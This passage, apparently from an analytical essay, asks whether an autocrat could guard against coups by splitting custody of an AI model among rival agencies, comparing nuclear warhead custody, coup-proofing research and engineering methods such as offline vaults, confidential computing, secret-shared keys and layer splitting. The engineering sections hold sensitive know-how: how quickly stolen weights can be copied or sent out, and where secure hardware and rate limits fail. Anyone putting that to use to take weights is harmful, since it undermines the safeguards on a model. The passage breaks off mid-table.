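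Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 620 warheads and stores nearly all of them away from their launchers. A few land-based missiles may carry warheads during exercises, and some American officials have told the researchers that submarines on patrol carry them too, though this is unconfirmed. Xi has purged many senior officers, including leaders of the Rocket Force, and the researchers think this makes him unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal times. In this case, an autocrat who distrusts his missile commanders does seem to keep the warheads away from them.

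These are estimates from satellite images, parades, documents and conversations with officials. Satellite images can show the entrance to a depot but not the warheads inside or the orders that would release them. Even the total is uncertain, because Kristensen and colleagues reach it only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new silos that China is still filling. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, many of them at higher readiness, and warheads for missiles that must launch within minutes cannot be stored in Shaanxi until they are needed.

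Keeping warheads apart from delivery systems makes the Chinese force more vulnerable to a surprise attack. Cunningham argues that separation would have become redundant once China had technical locks on its weapons, which it probably does, and that the leaders kept it because they put strict control ahead of survivability. This is the best evidence that an autocracy will accept the added vulnerability of divided custody even when it has an alternative. That vulnerability may matter less than it seems, however, because China has long planned to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, and as Narang observes, its retaliation has to be plausibly certain but need not be immediate.

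Isolated custody sites are also hard to staff. In 2017 China transferred warhead specialists to a remote site, which required scarce technicians to live there. A warhead store can operate with a modest number of such people, and their knowledge stays useful for years. A security service guarding AI models at a similar site would have to compete with technology companies for engineers. Those engineers' skills would quickly become outdated if secrecy cut them off from their field.

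### South Africa's two vaults

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and had dismantled them all by 1991. They were gun-type bombs, which fire one piece of uranium into another. Each bomb came in two halves, and *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux, 2019) describes how South Africa kept the halves in separate vaults.

To open a vault, the president had to give orders to the defense minister and the energy minister. The defense minister sent a code down through the armed forces, and the energy minister sent a different one through the Atomic Energy Corporation, which employed the nuclear scientists. A representative of each organization then brought half of the combination to Armscor, the state arms company that had custody of the bombs, and an Armscor official unlocked the vault. They had to repeat the procedure for the other half of the bomb. A mechanical lock still blocked the uranium projectile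 after assembly, and the air crew would receive the final arming code only just before releasing the weapon.

South Africa's procedure is the nearest precedent for a scheme in which three agencies must each contribute something, and it is well documented for this subject. Arceneaux drew on a 1990 memorandum by the chief of the armed forces and on 2016 interviews with people who had designed or supervised the program. However, the interviewees were recalling their own work from a quarter of a century earlier, and South Africa never carried out the full procedure in earnest.

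The arrangement was easy to accept because nobody expected to need the bombs quickly. The government planned to hint at their existence, then reveal them privately to the United States, and finally test one in the hope that Washington would intervene on South Africa's behalf. President P. W. Botha regarded them as political devices and would not let the army plan to use them in battle. When the generals asked for long-range missiles and fourteen warheads, he refused. Some senior officers had never wanted the program. General Constand Viljoen, who headed the armed forces in the early 1980s, preferred to spend the money on tanks and guns.

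An army that relied on AI for its supplies and intelligence would fight harder for custody than Viljoen's did. The South African case also doesn't show that dividing custody prevents a coup, because the apartheid government's civilian and military leaders were close allies who feared a revolution by the excluded majority rather than a coup.

### Other divided arsenals

Arceneaux and Feaver survey the remaining cases in a chapter of *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022), edited by Narang and Sagan. The armed forces operate the missiles and aircraft in each of the four states below.

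| State | Who held the warheads or their parts | What limits the case |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, early years | The civilian atomic energy commission held the nuclear cores | Official secrecy; present arrangements for submarines are unknown |
| India, until at least the mid-2000s | The atomic energy department held the cores, and a defense research agency held the detonators and triggers | Some newer missiles come in sealed canisters with the warhead already mounted |
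| Pakistan, in peacetime | A military-led organization keeps cores and detonators apart | The army dominates both custody and use |
| North Korea, in peacetime | The ruling party's military committee manages the warheads | Very little evidence |

India's three-way division resembles the ruler's scheme most closely. Like the American division, it has weakened because engineers built a weapon that arrives already assembled. Another chapter of the collection, by Christopher Clary, describes this as a general tendency. Many nuclear states began with disassembled weapons and later decided that readiness mattered more than the extra safety and control.

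Iraq under Saddam Hussein came closer than the nuclear states to putting a security service in charge of an unconventional weapon. By several accounts, its Special Security Organization, run by his close relatives, controlled the chemical and biological warheads, while missile units held the launchers. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam also reportedly told missile commanders to fire if a nuclear attack on Baghdad cut them off from him. Much of this comes from weapons inspectors, defectors and captured officials, some of whom had reasons to mislead. Nobody turned these weapons on Saddam, but divided custody was at most a small part of the reason, because he had many other protections.

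### Every state delegates, sooner or later

Soldiers or sailors need a complete weapon before they can fire it, so, as Narang points out, all nuclear states eventually delegate. He and Arceneaux both conclude that states differ only in when they do so.

Narang distinguishes four points at which states might delegate control of nuclear weapons. The United States delegated in peacetime during the Cold War, and Britain still does so with its missile submarines, whose crews have everything they need to launch. Pakistan and North Korea would probably delegate early in a crisis, before an enemy could cut their communications. South Africa, and Israel in the 1970s, would have waited until midway through a war they were losing to reveal or test a weapon, and might never have given one to ordinary troops. China would wait until very late, perhaps until after a nuclear attack on its territory.

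In *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, Arceneaux calls control of nuclear weapons delegative if commanders can use them in peacetime, conditional if they gain that ability early in a crisis, and assertive if they gain it late. In his account, the choice depends on whether the state has a nearby enemy with superior conventional forces, how severe the domestic threats to the regime are, and how much autonomy the armed forces have. A strong enemy pushes a state to delegate earlier, because weapons that troops can fire at once are better at deterring an invasion. Domestic threats push it to delegate later. Military autonomy determines the choice only when the regime faces neither danger.

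| Nearby, superior enemy | Serious domestic threat | Predicted control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Delegative | France in the Cold War |
| Yes | Yes | Conditional | Pakistan |
| No | Yes | Assertive | South Africa |
| No | No | Delegative if the military is autonomous, assertive if it is not | Britain; India |

There are so few nuclear states that a good theory is hard to distinguish from one fitted to the cases. Arceneaux and Feaver surveyed eight regional powers and found that every explanation they considered had a mixed record. Britain, and probably France, kept delegative control after the Soviet threat ended, which Arceneaux and Feaver attribute partly to bureaucratic inertia. A ruler who delegates control in an emergency may therefore have trouble taking it back.

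An autocrat with a dangerous neighbor and unreliable officers is in a position similar to Pakistan's. He would keep control of his AI divided in peacetime and give the army full use of it when war threatened. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general who faces a serious war has less to gain from seizing power, which makes the handover somewhat safer. But an enemy may take the handover for preparation to attack, and it gives the weapon to people who aren't used to handling it at the most stressful moment. Narang suggests that Pakistan could then have ten red lines instead of one, because every brigadier with a battery of short-range nuclear missiles might have to decide for himself whether the state was in mortal danger.

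Soldiers can rehearse with a dummy warhead, but they can learn little about an AI model's strengths and errors without using it. An army that received the model only on the eve of war would not know when to trust it, so the ruler would have to let soldiers practice with the working system beforehand.

### How far a model resembles a warhead

A warhead deters even in storage, and a state can go decades without taking one out to use it, but a model is useful to an army only while it is running. On every working day the chips must be on, the weights must be in their memory and the officers must have access. Because delegation depends on what people are practically able to do, a ruler who allows this has delegated in peacetime, regardless of his decrees. His arrangement would resemble those of Cold War America and Britain, at the opposite end of the scale from China, the precedent that makes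 the scheme attractive.

Narang thinks two kinds of state might delegate in peacetime: those with great confidence in their controls, and those so afraid of losing contact with their forces that they accept the danger of misuse. Even confident states have to worry about complacency and risks that accumulate over the years. He cites a 2007 incident at the American air base at Minot, where airmen mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and nobody noticed until it had flown to another US state.

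With AI the risks would accumulate much faster than with warheads, because a custodian might release a warhead once in a generation, while an AI system answers requests all day. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in a million is a serious misuse that slips past every check. If the army sends 100,000 requests a day, a serious misuse would get through every ten days on average. An error rate that is tolerable for releasing warheads would therefore be too high for an AI system.

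Rare orders also get more scrutiny. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an alert order to about thirty Soviet missile command centers, and Podvig reports that the crews at all but one recognized it as a mistake. An officer who approves the start-up of a data center every morning is unlikely to examine each request as closely.

Warheads are easy to count because each is a physical object that someone can check against a list. As the Soviet Union collapsed, its specialists brought thousands of tactical warheads back to Russia, apparently without incident. Model weights are harder to account for because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so an inspector who finds the file where it belongs can't conclude that nobody has stolen it.

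Each new warhead requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and China would have to produce more of these materials to build another 1,000 warheads by 2035, according to Kristensen and colleagues. A model can be copied onto a few disks, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. This difference matters most after a crisis, when a state that practices conditional control can collect its warheads, return them to the depot and restore the old division. If an agency copied the weights while it had access to them, taking back the original would not make the ruler any safer. The ruler's plan to divide control would therefore depend on technical locks that let the army use the model without being able to read the file.

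The parts of a bomb are also harder to replace than those of an AI system. Half a South African bomb was useless on its own, and a missile crew without a warhead could not buy one. By contrast, an agency in the ruler's scheme could buy chips or download an open-weight model.

Models also go out of date faster than warheads. One type of Chinese warhead now in service on long-range missiles came out of a testing program in the 1990s, whereas developers replace a leading model within months. Each replacement has to pass through all three agencies again, and each delay leaves the army with an older system. But rapid turnover also helps the ruler, because a stolen model loses much of its advantage in a year or two and so threatens him for much less time than a stolen warhead could.

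A leader can withdraw an army's access to AI more easily than he can take back a nuclear weapon. Once a Pakistani battery commander has a complete weapon in the field, his superiors may have no physical means of stopping him from using it. An army that reaches its model over a network loses access when the data center shuts down, but the shutdown depends on someone there being willing and able to carry it out.

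A ruler could make a model more like a warhead by leaving it idle. He might let the army use an ordinary model every day and keep his best one for emergencies, on disks in a vault that three officials had to open together. That would restore much of what made the Chinese and South African arrangements workable, including rare releases and time to question them. But he would get almost nothing from the better model while it sat there, and within a year the army's everyday model might well have overtaken it.

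## What statistical and comparative studies show about rival security forces

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but dozens have kept a second armed force to watch the first, which gives researchers enough cases for statistical study. They have mostly studied counterbalancing, where each rival force can operate on its own, whereas under split custody each agency controls only a part of the system. The findings may still apply to AI if their causes would also operate among agencies that share a model. For example, a finding that rival agencies do badly because they don't talk to one another would be useful to a ruler considering split custody, but a finding that presidential guards defeat coups because their soldiers shoot back would be of little use in judging an agency that only holds the keys to a model.

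### Whether officers try, and whether they succeed

Many early studies looked at rulers who set up rival forces and stayed in power, which can't show whether those forces kept them there. In *6+1 Questions* (2021), De Bruin explains that she also examined failures. She used more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to compile data on the security forces of 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. The data set, which she presented in *Mapping coercive institutions* (2021), describes how each force was supervised, staffed, equipped and deployed, so she could identify those able to stand up to an army.

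In these data, coup attempts are less likely to succeed against a ruler who counterbalances, but De Bruin found no sign that officers attempt fewer of them. Nearly half of all attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of her 2020 book, so lowering the success rate matters. Of the sixteen attempts she studied closely, twelve failed and four succeeded. Guards and militarized police have a reason to resist a coup, since a new regime would probably disband them to stop the old ruler from using them to fight his way back. Army size does not seem to explain the result, because it was only weakly related to both counterbalancing and coup success.

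Split custody creates no such defenders. If the security service refused to release the key, it would stop only plotters who needed the model, not a tank regiment on its way to the palace.

*If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) examines 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Plotters who captured the leader were significantly more likely to succeed, and they were less likely to capture him if he had a presidential guard independent of the regular army. Dividing control of an AI system among agencies does not physically protect the ruler, and it could even make him more valuable to capture. If all three agencies obey orders that carry his personal authorization, plotters who hold him and his credentials might control the whole system within hours. He would need some way to tell the agencies that he was acting under duress.

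De Bruin studies traditional military coups and excludes self-coups, so her research provides no evidence on whether rival agencies would restrain an autocrat who turned the AI on his own allies.

### The year after a ruler creates a rival

De Bruin found that coup attempts become more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new security force to prevent them. She attributes this to resentment in the army. New popular militias and intelligence services raised the risk, while new presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect.

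Her case studies only partly match this. Soldiers overthrew Kwame Nkrumah after he created a presidential guard in Ghana, and Modibo Keita after he created a popular militia in Mali. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created paramilitary police and stayed in power. Ghana fits poorly with the wider data, in which presidential guards were not especially dangerous.

A hypothetical example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a ruler faces a 6 percent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so his yearly risk of overthrow is 3 percent. A rival force reduces the success rate to one in three but raises the chance of an attempt to 9 percent in its first year, so his risk that year is still 3 percent. If the army's anger then fades and the chance of an attempt returns to 6 percent, his risk falls to 2 percent. If it doesn't fade, his risk stays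 at 3 percent and he faces more frequent attempts than before.

New intelligence services were among the riskier creations even though they tend to be weak in firepower, so having almost no troops might not make an agency of key-holders more acceptable to officers than a militia. What the army stands to lose probably matters more. Generals may accept rules about who keeps the weights if they have never controlled a model, but they would see the same rules as a demotion if they had been running one on their own machines. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators manage to fragment their forces despite the danger of retaliation, and builds on recent findings that timing is essential. For AI, the best time to divide control would be before any general had a working system to himself.

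The Strategy Bridge notes that De Bruin cannot rule out another explanation for the higher risk of coup attempts in the first year after a ruler creates a new force. Rulers may create these forces because they already expect a coup, so the existing threat could explain both the new force and the attempt. Likewise, if an autocrat divided control of AI because he feared a coup and his generals then attempted one, nobody could tell whether the division had provoked them.

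Armed rivals also make it more likely that a coup attempt will grow into a civil war. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that led to civil war. A key service without soldiers cannot fight a war, but the data centers would need guards. If the agency that ran them recruited its own guards, the ruler would have created another armed force around buildings the army depended on.

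### Why the coup studies disagree

Other studies of overlapping periods have reached different conclusions. Powell (2012), in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, examined coup attempts and their outcomes from 1961 to 2000. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, used data for 1975 to 1999 and proposed a U-shaped relationship, in which the risk of a coup falls as a ruler builds up a rival to the army, is lowest when there are about two equally strong organizations, and may rise again if he adds more. They found strong support for this in the data on attempts but not in the data on outcomes, which is nearly the reverse of De Bruin's results.

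| Study and measure | Effect on coup attempts | Effect on their success |
|---|---|---|
| Powell, number of ground forces | None found | None found |
| Powell, presence of paramilitary forces | Fewer attempts | Fewer successes |
| Böhmelt and Pilster, balance among forces | Fewer up to about two equal forces, then more | No robust effect |
| De Bruin, counterweights outside army command | No reduction; more attempts after a new force | Fewer successes |

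The entries for Powell come from Jin's *Coup-proofing: latent concept and measurement* (2024). Jin notes that results vary with the type of force, the data and the stage of the coup.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers count forces. A common index takes each organization's share *s* of the country's military personnel and calculates

*N* = 1/(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …)

Two equal forces give an *N* of 2, and three equal forces give 3. An army with 90 percent of the soldiers and a guard with 10 percent give only 1.22, because the guard is too small to raise *N* much. De Bruin looks instead at whether a force is outside the army's chain of command and equipped to resist it. A small but well-armed guard near the palace may decide a coup even if it barely changes *N*.

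The index cannot meaningfully measure split custody. Forty engineers who control the key would be a negligible share of the country's personnel, but they could stop the model from starting. The U-shaped curve therefore does not show that two AI custodians are safer than three, because it describes organizations that can fight one another.

Coup attempts are also a selected group, because officers usually go ahead only when they think they are likely to succeed. In a hypothetical set of ten plots, five would succeed. A rival force deters six, mostly ones that would have failed, and three of the remaining four succeed. The success rate rises from 50 to 75 percent, even though the number of successful coups falls from five to three. To deal with this problem, Powell used a selection model, which estimates the chance of an attempt and the chance of its success together.

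Rulers do not adopt these measures at random either. Suppose one dictator faces a 10 percent yearly risk of a coup and halves it by creating a guard, while another faces a 2 percent risk and does nothing. A simple comparison would make the guard look harmful, because the dictator who has one still faces a 5 percent risk. Jin points out that scholars disagree about the direction of this bias. Some find that leaders coup-proof when danger is rising, others that they do it when danger is low and the army is less able to retaliate. If leaders act when danger is low, a simple comparison would make the guard look more effective than it is. Any future comparison of regimes that split control of AI with regimes that do not would have the same problem and far fewer cases.

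Jin addresses the measurement problem by treating coup-proofing as a hidden quantity inferred from several visible signs, much as an examiner infers a student's ability from many questions. The signs include the number of security forces, civilians in cabinet posts, purges and cuts in military spending. A statistical model weights them according to the data and produces a score for each of 76 countries in each year from 1965 to 2005. Combining the signs fits how rulers behave, since they seldom rely on one measure, but it makes each measure's contribution harder to identify. A ruler thinking about AI custody would want to know those separate contributions.

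Rival security forces may matter little compared with the state of the economy. In *When to Expect a Coup d'État?*, Gassebner and colleagues (2016) tested 66 proposed causes of coups on monthly data from 164 countries between 1952 and 2011. They ran more than three million versions of their statistical model to see which causes held up regardless of what else they included. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence stood out. Gutmann, a co-author, wrote in a comment on De Bruin's book that his research had left him "unimpressed with the ability of counterbalancing to prevent coups". He wanted to see how her results on coup success would change with older measures of counterbalancing. Until someone makes that comparison, the effect she found on coup success is the best supported of the protective effects, and it depends most on soldiers being willing to fight.

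### Armies that cannot fight well

The evidence that coup-proofing hurts armies in war is more consistent. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, compared battlefield outcomes with how much each side had coup-proofed relative to its opponent. They argue that coup-proofing damages soldiers' leadership, initiative and coordination between units, so the more heavily coup-proofed side performs worse. The comparison with the opponent matters to a ruler because two armies whose governments both fear them may be equally clumsy. An autocrat who divides control of his AI would therefore be at less of a disadvantage if his likely enemy did the same.

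Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, found that regimes that coup-proof are substantially less likely to win wars between states, even after accounting for regime type and material strength. The same was true of states whose armies had a large internal role. Earlier studies had often judged relations between a government and its army by whether there had been a recent coup, which Narang and Talmadge consider misleading. By that measure, the United States and Iraq were alike when they fought in 1991. But Iraq had avoided coups because Saddam Hussein purged officers who might have been able to remove him and replaced them with loyal ones.

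*Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge 2016) divides the problem into promotion, training, command and information. The last column of the table applies these four headings to AI.

| Practice | Army organized for war | Army organized against coups | What divided AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Rewards competence in war or training | Rewards loyalty; capable officers may lose their posts | Put trusted relatives in charge of engineers |
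| Training | Rigorous and realistic, in small and large units | Restricted | Keep the agencies from rehearsing together |
| Command | One commander per unit, with freedom to act | Centralized and convoluted | Require several chiefs to agree before work starts |
| Information | Moves up, down and between units | Stays in separate channels | Leave data and fault reports inside each agency |

The problem with command applies most directly to a divided AI system, because the scheme itself splits command. Soldiers in an effective army never receive conflicting orders from two commanders, whereas the staff of a divided AI system answer to three chiefs, any of whom can stop the work. The problem with promotion is less certain to apply, because the ruler could choose able custodians, though he would have the same motive as Saddam to choose loyal ones.

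AI may have an advantage over armed forces when it comes to exercises. A large military exercise puts armed troops on the move, and a ruler who fears a coup can't be sure they won't turn against him. Rehearsing the use of an AI system doesn't require moving troops, so he has less reason to forbid it. But three agencies that often rehearse together will learn to run the model without him.

Talmadge applied her theory to North and South Vietnam between 1954 and 1975. Politicians interfered heavily in both armies, but North Vietnam's practices came close to her model of an army organized for war, while South Vietnam adopted many practices that weakened its army against an enemy that threatened the state's survival. In her theory, coup fears dominate when political institutions are weak and the government and army have a history of serious conflict. She calls the comparison a plausibility probe,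 a first check on whether a theory deserves fuller testing, so it can't establish how common the pattern is. It does suggest that an autocrat with a strong ruling party might be able to divide control of AI without crippling suspicion, though such a ruler has less need to divide it.

Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* adds the Iran-Iraq War of 1980 to 1988 and shows that a single regime may change its practices over time or treat some units differently from others. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, Saddam gave his generals more freedom and trained the Republican Guard harder, and Iraq retook the peninsula in 1988. A ruler could similarly relax the controls on AI for one trusted corps, which would then be the corps to monitor most closely.

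Quinlivan argued that rulers foster technical skill in the regular army, partly because skilled officers understand how risky a coup would be. Talmadge disagrees, arguing that rulers who fear coups often hinder skill because it makes officers dangerous. With AI, a ruler has less room to keep his custodians ignorant, because the staff of the key service cannot protect anyone if they cannot tell a genuine attestation from a forged one.

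Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, attributes the weakness of counterbalanced armies to money diverted from the regular forces and to obstacles to coordination. Split custody would save some of that money, since the agencies would share one set of chips and one model. It would not reduce the obstacles to coordination, because the arrangement is meant to create them.

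Coup-proofing can also leave a regime weaker against rebels. In a global sample of authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011, Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, found that heavily coup-proofed regimes were considerably more likely to have a civil war when the risk of a coup was high, but that coup-proofing made no difference when the risk was low. His explanation is that such regimes often have well-armed special units but hesitate to deploy them while a coup threatens. A ruler who feared a coup might also refuse to let the army start the AI model while a rebellion was spreading. But he would face a somewhat different choice, because a data center in the capital can serve both the border and the palace at once, which a brigade can't do.

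*Capital gains* (2026) argues that the degree of counterbalancing changes how distance from the capital affects the performance of government troops. If so, a national average hides much of coup-proofing's effect on an army. With AI, the equivalent of distance would be the quality of a unit's connection to the data center, which a ruler who controlled the network could degrade for commanders he distrusted.

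According to *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, leaders who have weakened their armies in this way look for substitutes, such as alliances or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Advanced AI would be another obvious substitute, because it could make a poorly led army more capable without giving its officers more independence. The rulers most attracted to AI might therefore be those whose armies are least able to use it. If they divided control of it among agencies that did not cooperate, they would bring back much of the weakness they had hoped it would fix.

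### Secret police that do not share what they know

*Coercive Institutions and State Violence under Authoritarianism* (Greitens, 2013) compares the internal security services of three anti-communist dictatorships during the Cold War, using archives, statistical and geographic data, and interviews with more than 140 people. Greitens argues that a ruler must choose which danger to prepare for. To guard against rivals in the elite, he creates several competing agencies and recruits from a narrow group, whereas to control the population he needs a unified service with informants throughout society. Rulers generally choose according to what they fear most when they take power, and the choice is hard to reverse.

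| Country | Organization of the security services | Violence by the state |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Fragmented at first; unified and broader from the early 1950s | Thousands killed in the early years, almost no executions in the last two decades of authoritarian rule |
| Philippines | Ferdinand Marcos made them more fragmented and exclusive | Rose steadily |
| South Korea | Fragmented and exclusive under Park Chung-hee; more unified under Chun Doo-hwan | Varied by period and region; lower under Chun |

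Greitens argues that fragmented services are more violent because they have stronger incentives to use force and lack the intelligence to identify particular opponents and stop them before they act. A unified service has more information about people and can use surveillance instead of killing, though this invades their privacy. The United States pressed all three governments to reduce abuses, so American pressure alone cannot explain why they developed so differently.

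Researchers understand fairly well how a ruler keeps agencies from pooling their knowledge. Arab Reform Initiative's *Coup-proofing Strategies in Turkey and Egypt* describes competing services with overlapping duties that are barred from operating jointly and have no channels of communication with each other. They report to the autocrat, who gives them their orders. If one agency knows a suspect's address and another knows whom he telephones, only someone at the top can connect the two.

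A shared AI model could do some of that connecting by searching both agencies' files and returning an answer without their officers meeting. But each agency would have to open its files to a system that its rival helps run, and the office that received the answers would learn what both agencies knew. Agencies that already hide information from each other would probably restrict what the model could search. Its reports would then rest on one agency's incomplete files, and an officer who acted on them might arrest the wrong people with more confidence than before.

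Greitens's comparison does not show how much of the harm comes from fragmentation alone, because the violent services she studied were also exclusive. Exclusive recruitment would have left them short of informants even if they had shared all their information. Split custody divides agencies without requiring any of them to recruit from one region or sect. *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression* (Mehrl and Choulis 2023) reports that recent studies of security institutions give only mixed support even to the common view that secret police organizations are connected with abuses such as torture and extrajudicial killing.

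Some states divide their security forces by task, such as fighting guerrillas and fighting foreign armies, without intending to set them against each other, and this specialization can make the forces more effective. The three agencies in the ruler's scheme would begin with distinct jobs, which is an advantage over Marcos's competing services. They would lose that advantage once the security service bought its own chips and the army began to train a model, because the agencies would then be competing to do the same work.

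## What engineering tests show about keeping weights and chips apart

Rivalry among the agencies protects a ruler only as long as each lacks something the others have. An agency with chips can try to copy the weights, and an agency with weights can buy chips, so the ruler would need technical barriers as well as orders to keep the two apart. Engineers have built or proposed five kinds of barrier. They differ mainly in where the weights can be read, which matters because anyone who can read the weights can copy them.

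| Method | Where the weights are readable | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline storage and physical delivery | In the vault, then in the data center | In use |
| Encrypted weights, with a key only for attested chips | Inside the approved chips | On sale as a commercial service |
| Different layers at different sites | Each site can read its own layers | Prototypes |
| Secret sharing and encrypted computation | Nowhere, if the method covers the weights as well as the questions | Prototypes, though secret sharing of keys is well established |
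| Chips that need signatures or an unexpired license | Inside the licensed chips | Proposal |

### Disks in a vault

The simplest method needs no new technology. The security service keeps the weights on disks that it never connects to a network. When the ruler approves a job, couriers carry the disks to the data center and the staff there load the model, much as OpenAI delivered a model's weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Afterwards the staff erase their machines and the couriers take the disks back.

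Until the delivery, the weights and chips are completely separate. The security service has a file it cannot run, the data-center agency has chips but no model, and the army has neither. The method doesn't slow the model down once it is running, but it takes time and labor because every new version requires another trip. A power failure erases the chips' memory, so it also requires another trip unless the data center keeps the file on its own disks.

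Delivering the weights to the chips ends the separation, because someone there can copy them before they go back to the vault. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a file of about one terabyte. Copying it to a portable disk at one gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes and leaves the originals intact.

Theft over a network is easier to slow down. If a model generates 1,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, the data center needs to send out only four kilobytes a second. If a device on the outgoing line enforced that limit, a thief would need almost eight years to send out a one-terabyte file of weights. But a data center that served a whole army might generate a million tokens a second, and under a limit high enough for that, a thief could send out the same file in three days. The limit also wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

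### Keys for approved chips

Encryption makes the courier unnecessary, because the data-center agency can store a file it cannot read. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format for distributing encrypted weights. But to run the model, an ordinary chip has to decrypt the weights, and the chip is in that agency's building.

Chip designers have responded with the trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware closes off from the machine's operator. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested one that combined Intel processors with eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips. The processors keep the model's software in memory encrypted with keys that the operator's system never has. They also sign a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and the AI chips add their own report. A remote custodian can trace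 the signatures back to the manufacturers before trusting the machine. The machine also encrypts data sent between the processors and the AI chips and among the chips.

The security service would check these reports before it released the key, and the other two agencies would never see the weights. But no lock would stop the service from decrypting its own copy and running it on other chips. The method also depends on the chip manufacturer, which the ruler did not appoint. Anyone with the manufacturer's signing keys could make a false report look genuine, so an autocrat who bought his chips abroad would be trusting a foreign company with part of his protection against coups. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break secure hardware, often using the kind of physical access that the data-center agency would have.

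Confidential computing slows a chip modestly. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla rented an H100, an earlier NVIDIA chip, from Google Cloud and ran two language models with the protection on and off. With it on, the chip produced 15 percent fewer tokens a second from a model with 7 billion parameters and 17 percent fewer from one with 30 billion. The first token of an answer took 22 and 28 percent longer to arrive, respectively. They advise operators to plan for 15 to 25 percent more capacity.

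On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid found that protection reduced performance by 1 to 3 percent after they tuned the software, but by 30 to 40 percent with some standard, untuned configurations. Most of the difference comes from the commands that the processor sends to the chip. Encryption adds at least 12 microseconds to each command, and untuned software sends them one at a time. In a test with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the researchers bundled the commands into one, the increase was 4 percent. Training on eight chips lost 10 to 13 percent of its performance because the chips had to encrypt the data they exchanged. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, measured how much the protection reduces performance but did not test whether it is secure. They also left out the time that attestation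 takes.

Confidential computing can slow the loading of a model more than the running of it. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested an H100 that switched repeatedly among several models. The chip did 45 to 70 percent more work without the protection, mainly because encrypted loading was slow. A ruler who wants the chips to reload the weights regularly, so that the custodian can reconsider, would also face this delay, but it may be tolerable if he runs a single model. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers of about 10 gigabytes a second to each chip, so eight chips could load one terabyte in about 13 seconds if the disks could supply it that fast.

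### A key in three shares

A security service that holds the whole key can release it to any chips it chooses. To prevent this, the ruler could divide the key and destroy the undivided copy. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes additive secret sharing, in which the shares add up to the secret.

Suppose the key is 4271, and everyone keeps only the last four digits of any sum. A dealer draws two random numbers, 8316 for the security service and 2907 for the data-center agency. The army gets 3048, because 8316 + 2907 + 3048 = 14,271, and the last four digits of that total are the key.

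Now suppose the security service and the data-center agency secretly compare shares. Theirs add up to 11,223, or 1223 after they drop the first digit. If the key were 0000, the army's share would have to be 8777. If the key were 9999, it would have to be 8776. Each of the 10,000 possible keys matches exactly one possible share for the army, and all of them are equally likely, so the two agencies have learned nothing. The same holds for any other pair. (They could still try all 10,000 keys in turn, but a real key of 256 binary digits has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.)

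The straight-line method described earlier lets any two holders rebuild the key. Additive sharing requires all three, so one lost or withheld share locks everyone out.

The dealer knows the key and might keep a copy. The agencies could do without a dealer if each generated a random number and sent it, encrypted, to attested chips. The chips would add the three numbers and use the total as the key to encrypt the weights, so nobody would see the key. But the people who trained the model had the weights before they were encrypted, and any copy they made then could be used without the key.

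Dividing the key changes who must consent to decrypting the weights, but it does not protect them afterward. The chips combine the key shares, decrypt the weights and keep them decrypted while the model runs, because ordinary calculation does not work on encrypted numbers. During that time, only the secure hardware keeps the data-center agency from reading the weights. If the hardware's security fails, the agency gets the whole model, however many people contributed to the key.

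### A model cut into layers

The ruler could split the model across several sites. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. The first site would run the early layers and send its results, a long list of numbers, to the second site, which would run the next layers and pass its own results on. The last site would produce a token, and the process would start again for the next one. Each site would hold only part of the model and could stop the whole model by withdrawing that part.

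Dividing a model between sites slows it down because data has to travel between them. In *Secure Multiparty Generative AI*, Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim (2024) divided Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, among machines connected over the internet. The model generated about 40 tokens a second on one machine and about one a second when the user's machine ran the outer layers and two groups of servers ran the rest. Some of the delay came from having three servers repeat each group's work as a check. Dedicated cables between government data centers would be faster, but intermediate results would still have to travel between the sites for every token.

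The security of this method depends on how hard it is to replace a missing fragment. In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) at the AI company DeepMind trained a network, replaced one of its layers with random numbers and measured how much training restored its original performance. They assumed that the attacker had everything except that layer, including all the training data or, if the network played a game, the game itself. The last column of the table gives the training needed for full recovery as a share of the original training. Each figure is the median of repeated runs, using whichever retraining procedure needed less training for that layer.

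| Task | Network | Cost of full recovery, depending on the layer |
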